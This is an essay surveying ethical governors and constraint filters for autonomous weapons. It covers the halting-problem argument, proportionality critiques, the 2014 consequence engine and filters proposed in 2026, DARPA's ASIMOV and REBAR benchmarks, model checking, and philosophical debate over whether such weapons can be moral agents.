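In a story by Englert and colleagues, a suspect engineer has written the software for a railway switch and hands over the source code. A robot must keep her in custody if some input would make the software send a train into a group of workers, and must release her otherwise. The researchers use the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop running on a given input, to show that no program can always make this decision correctly.

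Suppose a program A could always determine whether a given program stops on a given input. Then someone could write a program A′ that takes any program B and uses A to check whether B would stop when run on its own code. If B would stop, A′ loops forever; otherwise, A′ stops. When run on its own code, A′ would therefore stop if and only if it doesn't stop. This is a contradiction, so A cannot exist.

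The same problem arises with the switch software. For any program B, someone could write switch software that, given an input of length n, runs B for n steps and crashes the train only if B stops within them. Some input will then cause a crash exactly when B eventually stops. A robot that could always tell whether switch software might cause a crash could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. This is true even though the software runs quickly on every input, because the robot has to consider infinitely many inputs.

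In the military version, terrorists have tampered with the autopilots in convoys of cars. Drones land on suspicious vehicles, inspect the code, and must use deadly force "if (and only if)" the code is malicious.

A filter has to ensure that a weapon attacks only legitimate targets, not that it attacks all of them. A filter that blocks every attack meets this requirement perfectly. A more useful drone could test inputs one after another and fire only when it found one that made the autopilot crash the convoy. It would never attack a harmless convoy, and with unlimited time it would also catch every malicious one, because it would eventually reach the input that causes the crash.

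The theorem rules out a procedure that always reaches a verdict in finite time. The lack of one is terrible for an innocent engineer, who stays in custody while the robot searches. It does not harm the people in a harmless convoy, since a drone that searches forever never fires. It does harm the victims of malicious convoys that crash before the drone has found the right input. Their deaths matter, but the drone has not wrongfully killed them.

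Englert and colleagues concede that the impossible cases may be rare and contrived, and they do not say whether humans would do better. Their result refutes any promise of a weapon that always acts morally, but it does not refute Arkin's weaker claim that robots might do better than soldiers.

Their more practical worry is that governments will abuse the theorem. A state whose weapon had committed a war crime might call it "an unfortunate yet *provably* unavoidable exception". This excuse also fails because a weapon can always refuse to fire, so no theorem can prove that a wrongful killing was unavoidable.

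### Proportionality and the "marketing ruse"

Noto La Diega mainly argues that "artificial conscience", the idea of building ethics into weapons, is "a mere marketing ruse" to make the public accept the weapons. He groups it with other attempts to make machines seem human, such as Saudi Arabia granting citizenship to a robot called Sophia.

The army probably didn't fund Arkin's project for publicity, since it would then have likely spent more than $300,000 and taken more interest in the results. It is more plausible that the project improves the image of these weapons, because "ethical governor" is certainly a more soothing name than "constraint checker". But neither point shows that filters fail, since a safety device can help sell a product and still work, as airbags do.

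Noto La Diega's arguments about proportionality are better. He argues that commanders assess proportionality case by case, while a program can only apply a rule that someone fixed in advance. Under such a rule, a weapon might fire if fewer than ten children are near a terrorist. He asks who would have the legitimacy to decide, once and for all, that killing nine children is worth it. The governor's table of tolerated damage is also such a rule, though it uses categories such as "low" and "medium" instead of a number of children. He also objects that supporters choose examples with no civilians present, where proportionality has no role.

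Supporters can reply that a human commander makes the judgment beforehand and the weapon merely stays within it. Noto La Diega objects that a weapon with this kind of human involvement is not autonomous, and that guidance about hypothetical situations cannot replace an assessment. The first objection is mostly about terminology, because the usual American definition counts a weapon as autonomous if it picks its own targets within a commander's limits. The second is stronger. A vital convoy may become worthless as a target within an hour if the enemy surrenders the town it was heading for. The governor updates its evidence about nearby civilians, but it does not update the military necessity that a human assigned to the target.

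Fixed thresholds still have an advantage over a pilot's instinct about how many deaths are too many, because they are written down. Noto La Diega complains that programmers choose a machine's values out of public view, whereas legislators have to answer for theirs, but a government could publish a table of thresholds, or a court could demand it.

### The comparison with soldiers

Defenders of filters need only show that machines apply the law better than soldiers do. As Schieman recounts, Arkin's evidence about soldiers includes a US Army survey of troops returning from Iraq, which found permissive attitudes toward abuse and torture. Arkin expects robots to avoid errors caused by anger, fear and frustration, to have better sensors, and to judge harm to civilians more cautiously.

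Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis (2019), in *The Future of War*, go further and argue that only weapons bound by ethical rules should fight wars. They reason that soldiers shoot less accurately when tired, want to survive and may hate the enemy, while machines have none of these problems.

The relative standard changes how we judge the drone's list. Suppose exhausted soldiers in the invented town would flag 80% of the combatants and 10% of the civilians. Their list would contain 80 combatants and 90 civilians. The drone's list, with 45 civilians, would be a great improvement, even though a third of the people on it should not be there.

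But those figures are invented, and the argument depends on real ones. A survey of attitudes does not measure how often soldiers kill unlawfully, let alone how often they would do so in the situations where an army would send a drone. Umbrello and colleagues write that autonomous weapons will "always perform duties accurately", which is hard to reconcile with their admission that telling valid targets from invalid ones is the most significant obstacle. A machine's lack of emotion does not prevent it from mistaking a baker for a gunman. Schieman adds that soldiers who break the law nearly always understand what it requires of them, while machines do not yet have that understanding.

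Feelings also prevent some killings. Noto La Diega points out that soldiers may refuse a dictator's order to attack his own people. A filter would block the attack only if the dictator's engineers had written a rule against it.

A machine's strongest advantage may be that it can wait, because it has no life to protect. Its designers can therefore program it to treat anyone it is unsure about as a civilian. Noto La Diega objects that this would make the weapon much less effective. That is an odd objection from someone who wants to ban the weapons, but it does identify a danger. With a threshold of 0.9 and an accurate λ, the drone in the town would never fire on the basis of a flag, but its owners could make it do so by changing one number.

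### Filters since 2009

The governor only restrains a weapon, but Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory wanted a robot that would also act to prevent harm. Their 2014 "consequence engine" simulates the result of each available action before the robot moves. If every action leaves humans equally safe, the robot carries on with its task. Otherwise, it takes the action least dangerous to them.

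*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) reports tests on an e-puck, a small, simple robot that had to reach a target without falling into a hole. Other e-pucks played humans heading for the hole, and the robot could divert them by getting in their way. With one "human", it succeeded every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. Noise, starting positions and the time available affected the results.

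The experiment involved no weapon, but it shows that the rule "when in doubt, don't fire" assumes inaction will harm nobody. A system that defends a field hospital against missiles cannot assume this, because holding fire could let a missile hit the hospital.

Other researchers have tried to learn the rules from experts. GenEth, which Dennis and Fisher describe, uses ethicists' judgments about particular cases to work out a principle for choosing between two actions. Its designers connected it to a simulated care robot with six possible actions, such as recharging and reminding a patient to take medicine. Even for this simple task, the principle divided the possible comparisons into 13 regions.

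Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott have instead proposed a narrow filter that protects only marked persons and sites, such as an ambulance with a red cross. This avoids most of Schieman's obstacles, because the filter only has to recognize a symbol designed to be recognizable. It does not have to weigh harm against advantage or guess who is a combatant. But it would not protect the 45 civilians in the invented town, who wear no emblem, or the wounded in Schieman's unmarked cars. Enemies might also paint red crosses on their trucks, although the Geneva Conventions forbid it. Still, a filter that reliably protects marked persons and sites may save more lives than one that tries to cover every case but is unreliable, provided that nobody assumes an attack is lawful because the filter did not block it.

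Two proposals from 2026 are more ambitious. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, describe a filter that corrects a command as little as possible. If the controller proposes action u₀, the filter chooses the action u that minimizes:

(u − u₀)² + η × Ψ(u)

Here Ψ (psi) measures how badly u violates the norms, and η (eta) sets how much violations count. Suppose the controller proposes a speed of 10, the limit is 8, and Ψ is the amount by which the robot exceeds the limit. If η is 4, the filter chooses 8. If η is 2, it chooses 9, because it then penalizes a small violation less than a larger change to the command. The filter discourages violations without forbidding them. This may be sensible for speed, but a weapon should spare a hospital even when that requires a long detour. The filter also cannot choose an intermediate action when the decision is whether to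 fire a missile.

Batzorig and colleagues tested the filter on four simulated agents that crossed a shared space to reach their own goals, over 200 runs:

| Filter | Time steps with a near-collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 96.4% |
| Checks each agent alone | 17.9% | 95.8% |
| Also checks pairs of agents | 3.1% | 92.2% |
| Also checks the whole group | 2.4% | 91.5% |

The test involved no weapons or laws, and the framework assumes that someone has already specified the norms. But checking each agent separately achieved almost nothing (second row), which matters for weapons because Arkin's governor checks one robot's attacks one at a time. Two drones could each stay within the permitted damage to the same street but together exceed it.

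*A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) combines a small language model with a fixed rule. The model reads a description of a task and estimates the probability that the task is unsafe. The governor calculates a risk score from this probability (weight 0.6), the model's uncertainty (0.2) and the variance of its probabilities (0.2). If the score reaches a threshold, the governor moves a robot arm to a safe position. The variance term is a strange choice because, with only two categories, variance is highest when the model is most certain, so it partly cancels the uncertainty term.

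The training data were everyday moral judgments, and the robot arm existed only in simulation. The model classified 2,039 of 2,782 descriptions correctly, or about 73%. It raised 324 false alarms and missed 419 unsafe cases, about a third of all the unsafe ones. That miss rate does not support replacing soldiers with such a system. The model's error on new examples grew as training went on, a sign that it was memorizing the training examples. Like the 2009 governor, the system depends on someone else's description of the scene.

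### Testing weapons against the law

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, is trying to make such comparisons systematic. Its *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values* describes the program of the same name (ASIMOV), which aims to give military testers a common language for how ethically difficult a situation is and how well an autonomous system behaves in it. Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales won one of the contracts, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). DARPA also describes adherence to the commander's intent as a key part of the work. This is reasonable to measure, but it doesn't establish that the system acts lawfully, since a commander can intend a crime.

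The simulation company Duality AI (2025) joined the program with Kitware, a software company. Staff from both firms helped to write *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark, or standard test, that shows what this kind of measurement involves. *REBAR* breaks down five principles, such as reliability and traceability, into 135 things that a simulator can record. It demonstrates the method on a simulated quadcopter that searches an area and reports what it finds, such as a mobile radar, but does not attack anything.

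Each test has an "ethical difficulty" from 0 to 100. For spotting vehicles, this depends on rain, fog, altitude and the time of day. In the example, the drone passes if it detects the vehicle in at least half the relevant video frames. This mostly measures how well the drone can see, which is useful because Arkin's team had to assume that ability. But fog doesn't affect how hard it is to judge whether harm would be excessive.

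A drone can score higher on the benchmark by failing a check. Suppose it faces three checks with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80. If it passes them all, it scores 30, because the benchmark certifies a system only to the lowest difficulty involved. If it fails the check rated 30, that check drops out of the calculation and the score rises to 50, while a separate confidence figure falls from 100% to about 67%. Diller and colleagues point out this effect and report both numbers, but a buyer who looked only at the headline score would prefer the drone that failed a check.

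Other tests deal more directly with the use of force. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) presents a hypothetical autonomous weapon whose rules of engagement create tension between protecting its own side and keeping civilian harm proportionate. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) concerns language models that advise military commanders, and argues that benchmarks are necessary but cannot settle what counts as lawful military action. That seems right, because a test needs agreed correct answers. Lawyers could agree on them for marked ambulances, but they have no agreed threshold for excessive harm.

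### What a proof covers

Testing can cover only a sample of situations, so Englert and colleagues want manufacturers to supply a specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. This is compatible with their theorem because, although no program can judge every possible piece of software, engineers can write a particular piece so that such a proof is possible.

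Dennis and colleagues did something similar for the consequence engine, using model checking, in which a program explores every possible run of a system. They checked a rewritten version of the engine, not the code that had run on the e-pucks. They placed this version in a five-by-five grid with a robot, two humans, and a hole in the middle. Each human had a 50% chance of moving toward the hole at every step.

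They proved that the robot always reached its goal, and that a human never fell into the hole if the robot believed that human was in danger and believed it had a safe path to them. The robot obeyed its ethical rules in every possible run, but only one of the two humans was always safe. The other fell in with a probability of about 72%. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner, the closest it could safely get to its goal, and this often left the hole between it and the human who needed help.

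Dennis and colleagues then checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions and tried every combination of four possible outcomes for each, from a human in the hole to a robot in a collision. They proved that the engine would choose an action predicted to put a human in the hole only if every other action was predicted to do the same. Because the proof concerns predictions, the engine can choose a fatal action without violating the theorem if the simulator wrongly predicts that a human will be safe.

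Later work has the same structure. Dennis and Fisher describe ETHAN, a system that chooses between emergency plans for unmanned aircraft. Model checking showed that it picked a plan that broke an ethical principle only when all the other plans were worse, but each plan came already labelled with the principles it broke. They suggest explicitly separating the module that applies the rules from several others that supply the evidence, so that engineers can verify the rules separately from the accuracy of the evidence.

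Verification would help investigators. If a verified filter allowed an unlawful attack, they could largely set aside the possibility that the program had misapplied its rules, and ask who wrote the rules and where the evidence came from. Verification would help the people in the invented town much less. Engineers could correctly prove that the filter never allows an attack on anyone the drone has listed as a civilian, but the 45 civilians on the target list would still be in danger because the drone has listed them as combatants.

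## Does a filter make a weapon a moral agent?

Suppose engineers have solved every problem described so far. The weapon never mistakes a baker for a gunman, lawyers have turned the whole law into workable rules, and a proof shows that the filter always applies them. That weapon would obey the law better than any army has, but it would not necessarily be a moral agent. A lock on a medicine cabinet may save a child from poisoning, but people don't give the lock moral credit.

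The answer depends on what a moral agent has to be able to do, and philosophers have set the bar at very different heights.

### Where the governor stands

In 2006 the philosopher James Moor distinguished four grades of ethical agent, which run from almost any machine to an ordinary adult.

| Grade | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical-impact agent | Its operation does people good or harm | A watch that gets a surgeon to work on time |
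| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built it so that it avoids certain wrongs | A cash machine that pays out the right amount |
| Explicit ethical agent | It represents ethical categories and works out what to do from them | A program that weighs a patient's wishes against the patient's health |
| Full ethical agent | It makes ethical judgments and can justify them, and has consciousness, intentions and free will | An adult human being |

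Every weapon belongs at least to the first grade. A gun turret with a metal stop that keeps it from swinging toward its own ship belongs to the second, because its safety comes from how it is built and it holds no information about ships. Arkin's governor seems to belong to the third, because it stores prohibitions, checks a proposed attack against them and can report which one blocked it.

The governor only just qualifies as an explicit agent, though, because the meanings of its ethical terms don't affect how the software runs. If an engineer renamed "TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark" as "X17" throughout, the governor would block the same attacks. The people who read its reports connect the label with churches and graves. Anyone who thinks an explicit agent must also cope with cases its programmers did not foresee should call the governor an implicit agent.

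A weapon with a filter is nowhere near the fourth grade of moral agency. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), argues that because autonomous weapons inherit their goals from people rather than choosing them, they cannot commit war crimes and "can only malfunction or make mistakes".

In *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen place machines on two scales, one for how independently a machine operates and one for how sensitive it is to what matters morally. An airliner's autopilot is high on the first scale and low on the second, while a program that only advises doctors on ethical dilemmas is the reverse. A machine has "operational morality" if its designers anticipated the situations it would meet and decided what it should do in them. It has "functional morality" if it can assess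 some of the morally important features of a situation itself. A full moral agent would be at the top of both scales.

Most of the governor's morality is operational, because people decided the rules beforehand, such as not attacking when a cemetery is nearby. The search for a proportionate attack is a little different, because in the convoy scenario the software itself found the release position that spared the hospital and the apartment building. This is a low grade of functional morality, since people had already specified whose deaths count and how many were acceptable.

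Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in 2004 that a machine can be a moral agent without having a mind. They count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil. One of their examples is a search-and-rescue dog, which is playing a game and deserves no moral credit but is still the source of something good. Floridi and Sanders conclude that artificial agents can be "accountable" without being responsible.

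The governor alone fails Floridi and Sanders's test, because it does nothing until the controller proposes an attack and it never alters its own constraints. The complete weapon might pass, particularly with the ethical adaptor, which switches off weapons after a bad strike. But Floridi and Sanders define agency relative to a level of description, so even this result depends on the observer. Someone on the ground may think the robot has changed its behavior, while an engineer who can read the code may see it following one fixed rule.

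They use "accountable" in a much weaker sense than usual, so their conclusion doesn't show that a filter makes a weapon accountable in the ordinary sense. Their accountable agent is a source of good or evil that people can identify and correct, and it need not explain anything to anyone. The guard dog at the builder's yard comes close to being accountable in this sense. The filter also makes little difference to whether a weapon is a moral agent. A drone without a filter that adapted its tactics and massacred a village would also be a moral agent on their view, though an evil one. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, calls accounts like theirs "highly revisionary" because they replace the usual criteria with more inclusive ones. That seems right, and a weapon could be accountable in their sense without giving a dead villager's family anything they would recognize as an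 account of the killing.

### Matthias against the steam governor

The philosopher Andreas Matthias, in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), argues that the design's name makes a "dangerously misleading" comparison with James Watt's governor, and he makes five complaints about the design.

The owner of a steam engine wants its governor to work, since an engine that runs too fast may wreck the factory. Arkin's governor, however, restrains operators who may not want restraint, because it blocks attacks they are trying to carry out. Their side also designs and controls the device. Matthias concludes that this conflict of interest makes effective control impossible.

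Armies do bind themselves, and some court-martial their own soldiers, so "impossible" is too strong. But the conflict is worst when a commander is losing a battle, because the commander then has the most reason to switch off a constraint just when it is blocking the most attacks. A steam engine's owner, by contrast, needs the governor more the faster the engine runs.

Matthias also objects to describing ethics as feedback. Watt's governor compares the engine's speed with a set speed and corrects the difference, so the metaphor suggests that every situation has a "reference ethical action" from which behavior may stray. Moral situations rarely have a single such action. A patrol that finds a wounded enemy might carry him to a hospital, leave a medic with him or radio his own side to fetch him, and none of these is a deviation from the others. The objection applies more to the metaphor than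 to the 2009 governor, which rules out forbidden attacks and leaves everything else to the controller rather than steering toward an ideal act. The "mechanical conscience" of 2026, which pulls a speed of 10 back toward 8, is closer to the kind of feedback Matthias describes.

The third complaint is that the design leaves out conscience and dissent, which Matthias considers central to morality. At My Lai in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson saw American soldiers killing Vietnamese villagers. He landed between them and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked the people he was trying to rescue. A governor could have kept a robot from joining the massacre, which would have been worth a great deal, but it could not have done what Thompson did. It cannot object to its own rules or to the people who wrote them, and because it only withholds fire, it cannot step in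 to protect anyone.

Fourth, Matthias accuses Arkin of confusing laws, the principles of just war, rules of engagement and moral rules. These differ in who makes them and who can change them. States make laws of war by agreement, and a general can issue or withdraw rules of engagement, but nobody can make cruelty right by changing a rule. The governor stores the general's orders and the law in different databases, but its logic treats a prohibition that applies in the same way whichever database it comes from, and Arkin's team calls any response that satisfies all the constraints "ethical". Arkin could answer this objection by renaming the device a legal governor, which would be more accurate but would no longer suggest that the weapon has morals.

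In an interview with a German student journal (Reisener and Lehr, 2012, *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*), Matthias adds an example from the rules of engagement for the Kosovo conflict, which Arkin reproduces in a book. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects. Another makes enemy aircraft in enemy airspace legitimate targets, and Matthias reads it as covering any plane that the enemy's civil aviation authority controls, including airliners. He concludes that contradictory rules cannot guide a machine.

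The governor would handle this contradiction quite well. Its prohibitions always override its obligations, so the system would not fire as long as it recognized the airliner as civilian. But the Kosovo rules don't specify which takes priority. Arkin's team decided that when it designed the formula, and a less careful team could have decided the opposite.

The last complaint is that such designs would regulate killing out of public view. Matthias tells Reisener and Lehr that a closed circle of military officials writes the rules of engagement, and that only a few developers know what the code does. An impartial morality would sometimes favor the enemy, so he does not expect an army to program one. He wants independent third parties to build the moral modules under democratic control, with the whole program open to inspection, even by the enemy.

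If the filter's rules were fully public, an enemy would learn exactly how close to a cemetery to park its tanks to protect them from attack. Independent inspectors sworn to secrecy would avoid this problem and address most of the complaint about a lack of openness.

### Obeying a rule and judging

A post about the ethical governor on the Oxford Politics Blog makes a more basic objection. It argues that an act gets its ethical significance from an agent's conscious judgment that it is right, and that judging includes bearing responsibility for the judgment and its consequences. Acting in accordance with the law is not enough, since stones also act in accordance with the law against murder. On this view, even if the governor's outputs matched the law perfectly, they would only run "parallel" to it.

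Kant made a similar distinction with a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same price. If he does it because cheating is bad for business, his behavior conforms to duty, but he does not act from duty. The governor is further from acting from duty than the shopkeeper because, unlike him, it does not understand the wrong it avoids.

This argument is convincing about moral agency, but as an objection to using the governor it would apply equally to a guided missile, which also judges nothing between launch and impact. Lawyers can still readily call a missile strike lawful or unlawful, because they look at the judgment of the people who launched it. The blogger replies that the engineers of a governor supply only possibilities for action and do not judge the case that arises. But a commander who sends the weapon into a kill zone does judge the place, the period and the class of targets,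 although nobody judges the particular man at the grave.

Could a better program supply that judgment? Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that none could. *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, sets out their argument like this:

1. A weapon can exercise moral judgment only if people can codify moral judgment, that is, reduce it to a complete list of principles.
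2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. So a weapon cannot exercise moral judgment.

For the second premise, they rely on philosophers such as John McDowell, who held that even the subtlest moral code would sometimes give a plainly wrong answer if someone applied it mechanically. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgment rests on general principles at all.

The first premise is the weaker one. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that a programmer need not write down any moral principles, because a machine could infer its own from a large set of examples. Engineers might also one day copy the workings of a human brain. These ideas were mostly unrealized in 2015, but today's language models have learned to discuss cruelty and fairness from large amounts of text, without anyone giving them a complete list of principles. Whether they make moral judgments is still open to dispute,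 but the lack of a list no longer settles the question. The argument is still a good one against the 2009 governor, which has only its list.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues have a second argument that does not depend on codes. They say that even if a machine always reached the same verdict as a good person, it would not do so for the right reasons, and that decisions about life and death require the right reasons.

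Purves and colleagues support this with a story, quoted at length in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021). A sociopath joins the army of a country that is defending itself against invasion. He gets no pleasure from hurting people, but he does not see their suffering as a reason against anything, and he likes following orders. He kills many enemy soldiers, always within the rules of distinction and proportionality. Most people feel that an army should not want such a man, and Purves and colleagues think that anyone who feels this way should feel the same about an autonomous weapon.

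But ordinary soldiers often fall short of the standard too. A conscript may fire on a lawful target without thinking, because the sergeant told him to. He acts from obedience or fear, and would fail a test that required moral reasons for each shot. Unlike the sociopath, though, he could see a reason to refuse if the sergeant pointed at a group of children, and people could blame him for ignoring it if he fired anyway. He has the capacity that moral agency requires, which the governor lacks, even though he did not use it when he fired on the lawful target.

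The conscript therefore remains a moral agent while failing the test of right reasons. This supports the conclusion that the governor is not an agent, but it does little to support the claim that armies should prefer soldiers, because armies actually send conscripts into battle, some of whom are frightened, bored or full of hatred. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reasons is morally preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones; soldiers would be preferable only in an ideal army.

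Dombrovszki replies instead that the traditional theory of just war requires right intention only of those who take a country to war, not of every private, and that a chain of command exists so that commanders carry the responsibility. Armies want weapons without moral feelings because such weapons will carry out orders exactly, so the likeness to the sociopath is "not a bug, but a feature". This is a fair account of the tradition, but it will not reassure anyone who thinks its standard for privates is too low.

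Dombrovszki also compares autonomous weapons to self-driving cars, which sometimes make decisions that kill and have no moral reasons for them either. Purves and colleagues answer that the cars have a peaceful purpose and rarely make such decisions, while a weapon makes them all the time. Dombrovszki objects that only accidental killings of noncombatants should count, which would make the difference in frequency small. But the objection that a machine has no moral reasons applies to lawful killings as well, so leaving them out assumes what Dombrovszki has to prove.

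An ordinary landmine kills whoever steps on it, while a more advanced one might recognize a child and not explode. Purves and colleagues accept the strangest consequence of their objection, which is that it applies only to the advanced mine. Only that mine selects whom to kill, and it does so without the right reasons. They add that other considerations can outweigh the objection, and here the child's life surely does. But it is hard to see what there is to outweigh, because the ability to spare children makes the mine better in every respect that anyone walking across the field could care about.

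### What the victim could complain of

A weapon does not act for reasons, and perhaps this matters because it wrongs the person killed. That wrong has to be separate from the death itself, since a conscientious enemy can also kill a soldier who is a lawful target.

Philosophical Disquisitions illustrates the stakes with invented numbers. A human soldier with sound moral judgment picks an inappropriate target 20% of the time, because he is slow and misreads the scene. A machine with no moral judgment does so 5% of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, soldiers would pick 200 inappropriate targets and machines would pick 50. Someone who prefers the soldiers for the quality of their reasons would have to defend that preference to the 150 additional people attacked by mistake, who would gain very little from the soldiers' moral reasoning.

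The case for a separate wrong is stronger for lawful targets. In *Robots and Respect*, Robert Sparrow argues that something is ethically wrong even when a machine's targeting would be lawful. According to Madock's *Robot warfare* (2024), Sparrow draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that hostility is a relation between persons, so even an enemy is owed a certain respect as a person. What counts as respect depends partly on shared social understandings, and Sparrow treats the widespread revulsion at killer robots as evidence that using them fails to show that respect.

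Skerker, Purves and Jenkins make this intuition more precise in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. They argue that soldiers on each side give up their right not to be attacked, but only for attacks by human beings, who can understand what a life is worth. An army that sends a robot to kill them violates the terms on which they gave up that right.

Nobody signs such a contract, so its terms have to come from what soldiers can reasonably think they have accepted. Soldiers have faced mines, which have no understanding, for well over a century. Skerker and colleagues could say that mines also break the terms, but then their objection would no longer be specific to autonomous weapons.

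Madock tries to refute all these views with one thought experiment, in which nations agree to settle their wars by sending only machines to fight in an empty zone. Madock argues that this must be permissible because nobody dies, yet it would be forbidden on Sparrow's view and on that of Purves and colleagues. The argument fails against Sparrow because the demand for respect protects human targets, and Madock's war has none.

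MacIntosh (2014), in the draft *Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation*, answers the complaint about dignity with cases that have human targets. If a murderous army were about to overrun your village and an automatic sentry gun were the only defense, you would switch it on. Dying at a machine's hands might even be easier to bear, because no one is looking at you with contempt and refusing your pleas. A man dying of thirst in the desert would accept water dropped by a drone, and MacIntosh asks why a harm should be different from a benefit.

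People need a justification for being harmed but not for being helped, so someone may happily buy a drink from a vending machine and still object to being sentenced by a machine. The village example is stronger, but it shows only that any wrong in robotic killing can be outweighed, not that there is no wrong.

Any complaint the victim has is against the people who sent the weapon, for failing to show respect or breaking the terms. It is no reason to treat the weapon as a wrongdoer, and adding a filter would not resolve it.

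### The case for having no discretion

In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, MacIntosh (2016), a philosopher at Dalhousie University, treats the governor's lack of judgment, which has so far counted against it, as a virtue. The rule of law means that people live under impartial principles and not under the whims of whoever is in charge. Human officials are biased, tired and weak-willed, whereas robots could be "unbiased and tireless engines of legal purpose". MacIntosh therefore thinks that a commitment to the rule of law requires automating its administration and enforcement as far as possible.

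He also denies that a machine needs the whole of morality. Human institutions already divide the work among legislators who make laws, judges who interpret them, and police who enforce them, and nobody expects a detective to be good at selecting juries. The people at each level carry out decisions from above almost like automata. A machine therefore has to match only the fallible person whose job it takes over. *A case for "killer robots"* reports that Burri reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Burri holds that a weapon need not deliberate morally if a conscientious commander uses it only where it can recognize conditions that are sufficient for a permissible attack.

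MacIntosh's military example is a civil war in which one side deserves help but might use donated guns for revenge against an old religious enemy. An outside power could instead send autonomous weapons programmed to fight but not to take revenge. The example is attractive, but it moves discretion from the local fighters to the outside power, which makes a single decision that governs every later shot. The rule of law limits the powerful as well as their agents, and it normally requires public rules and a forum for challenging them. If the outside power writes the weapons' constraints in secret, the machines may just be applying one government's preferences impartially. MacIntosh hopes that fellow programmers, legislators, citizens and interest groups will check the design, but Matthias complains that no such checking happens.

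MacIntosh sees a deeper difficulty with his own argument. It fits what he calls the "rote" conception, on which law consists of unambiguous rules that officials apply literally. On the "deliberation" conception, law is a continuing argument about ambiguous rules and how far they reach. The ban on excessive civilian harm seems much closer to the deliberation conception, while parking fines fit the rote conception well.

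In the 2014 draft he suggests that machines could manage even there, because judges can usually find support in the books for several different verdicts. If a machine chose among them by "flipping a coin" and then compiled an argument for its choice, people who did not know this might find the result plausible. That may be true, but it is a poor argument for using such a machine, because someone who loses a case is entitled to expect that the reasons in the judgment influenced the outcome. Someone whose house lies in a blast radius is entitled to at least as much.

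The draft also sets a high bar for agency. MacIntosh holds that a device is accountable, in place of its makers and users, only if it can choose its own ends, justify its choices, respond to counterarguments, learn morally from others and know at first hand what it is like to suffer. He writes that people should release an autonomous device "into the wild" only when it can do the right thing for the right reasons. Taken literally, this would forbid the sentry gun in his own village, so he presumably means devices that operate under nobody's direction. On either reading, MacIntosh, a strong defender of these weapons, agrees with their critics that a rule-following machine is not accountable for anything.

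### A weapon with good habits

The philosopher Don Howard also defends autonomous weapons, but wants to give them more than rules. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, published by the Dakota Digital Academy, praises Arkin's design as a beginning. Howard cites the American attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. A drone with Arkin's software and the hospital's coordinates "simply would not have fired", he writes, unless a human had overridden it.

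A filter that relies on the hospital's coordinates can fail if they are missing. The US military's own investigation found that the gunship's crew had taken off without the information that marked the hospital as a protected site. A drone launched in the same hurry might have lacked it too.

Howard accepts the old objection that no list of rules covers every situation. He and others are therefore working on machines that learn morality as children do, by forming habits through experience. They take the idea from virtue ethics, the tradition descended from Aristotle that puts good character before rules, and implement it with neural networks. The learned habits would supplement Arkin's constraints.

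Arkin has rejected the neural-network approach because a neural network is a "black box". It cannot reconstruct a justification for what it did, which he regards as a minimum for a moral machine, and its operator cannot reliably predict its behavior. Howard replies that people are also unpredictable and that their justifications are mostly rationalizations after the fact, so he questions why robots should be held to a higher standard.

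One answer is that the people in a platoon are unpredictable in different ways, and some may object to what the others are doing, whereas a thousand drones with the same network will all make the same mistake at the same time. Howard says that people should value moral diversity among robots, as they do among humans, but an army that buys only one model has no such diversity. He adds that weapons need less diversity than other robots because most states already accept the same laws of war.

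The word "virtuous" is also a problem, because for Aristotle a person who behaves honestly is honest only if they choose the honest act for its own sake. Training could give a weapon the steady habit of sparing the wounded, which would answer the objection that nobody can codify morality. It would not answer the objection about right reasons. Howard's machine would behave better than the governor, but its habit might be as empty of reasons as the governor's formula.

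### Systems that reason in words

Semler's article offers the most careful case that a machine could be a moral agent. Many philosophers deny this because machines have no phenomenal consciousness, meaning there is nothing it feels like to be a machine. Semler keeps the usual demanding standards for moral agency and argues that an agent could meet them without feeling anything.

Semler argues that a moral agent needs four capacities. First, it must be able to act intentionally, which takes beliefs, desires and intentions. Most theories define these by what they do rather than how they feel. Believing that Switzerland is a country, for example, involves no particular feeling. Second, it needs moral concepts, such as wrongness and pain. Someone who has never felt pain could still know that people want to avoid it and that causing it is bad. Third, it must respond to moral reasons, which means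 noticing what matters, counting it for or against an action, and changing course when the reasons change. Fourth, it must understand why things are wrong. Semler uses the philosopher Alison Hills's list of the abilities this involves, which includes following someone else's explanation, giving one's own, and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case.

Semler also replies to Purves and colleagues that if the problem is that morality cannot be codified, it comes from how people program machines and has nothing to do with consciousness. On this view, a machine that did not rely on codified rules could avoid the problem.

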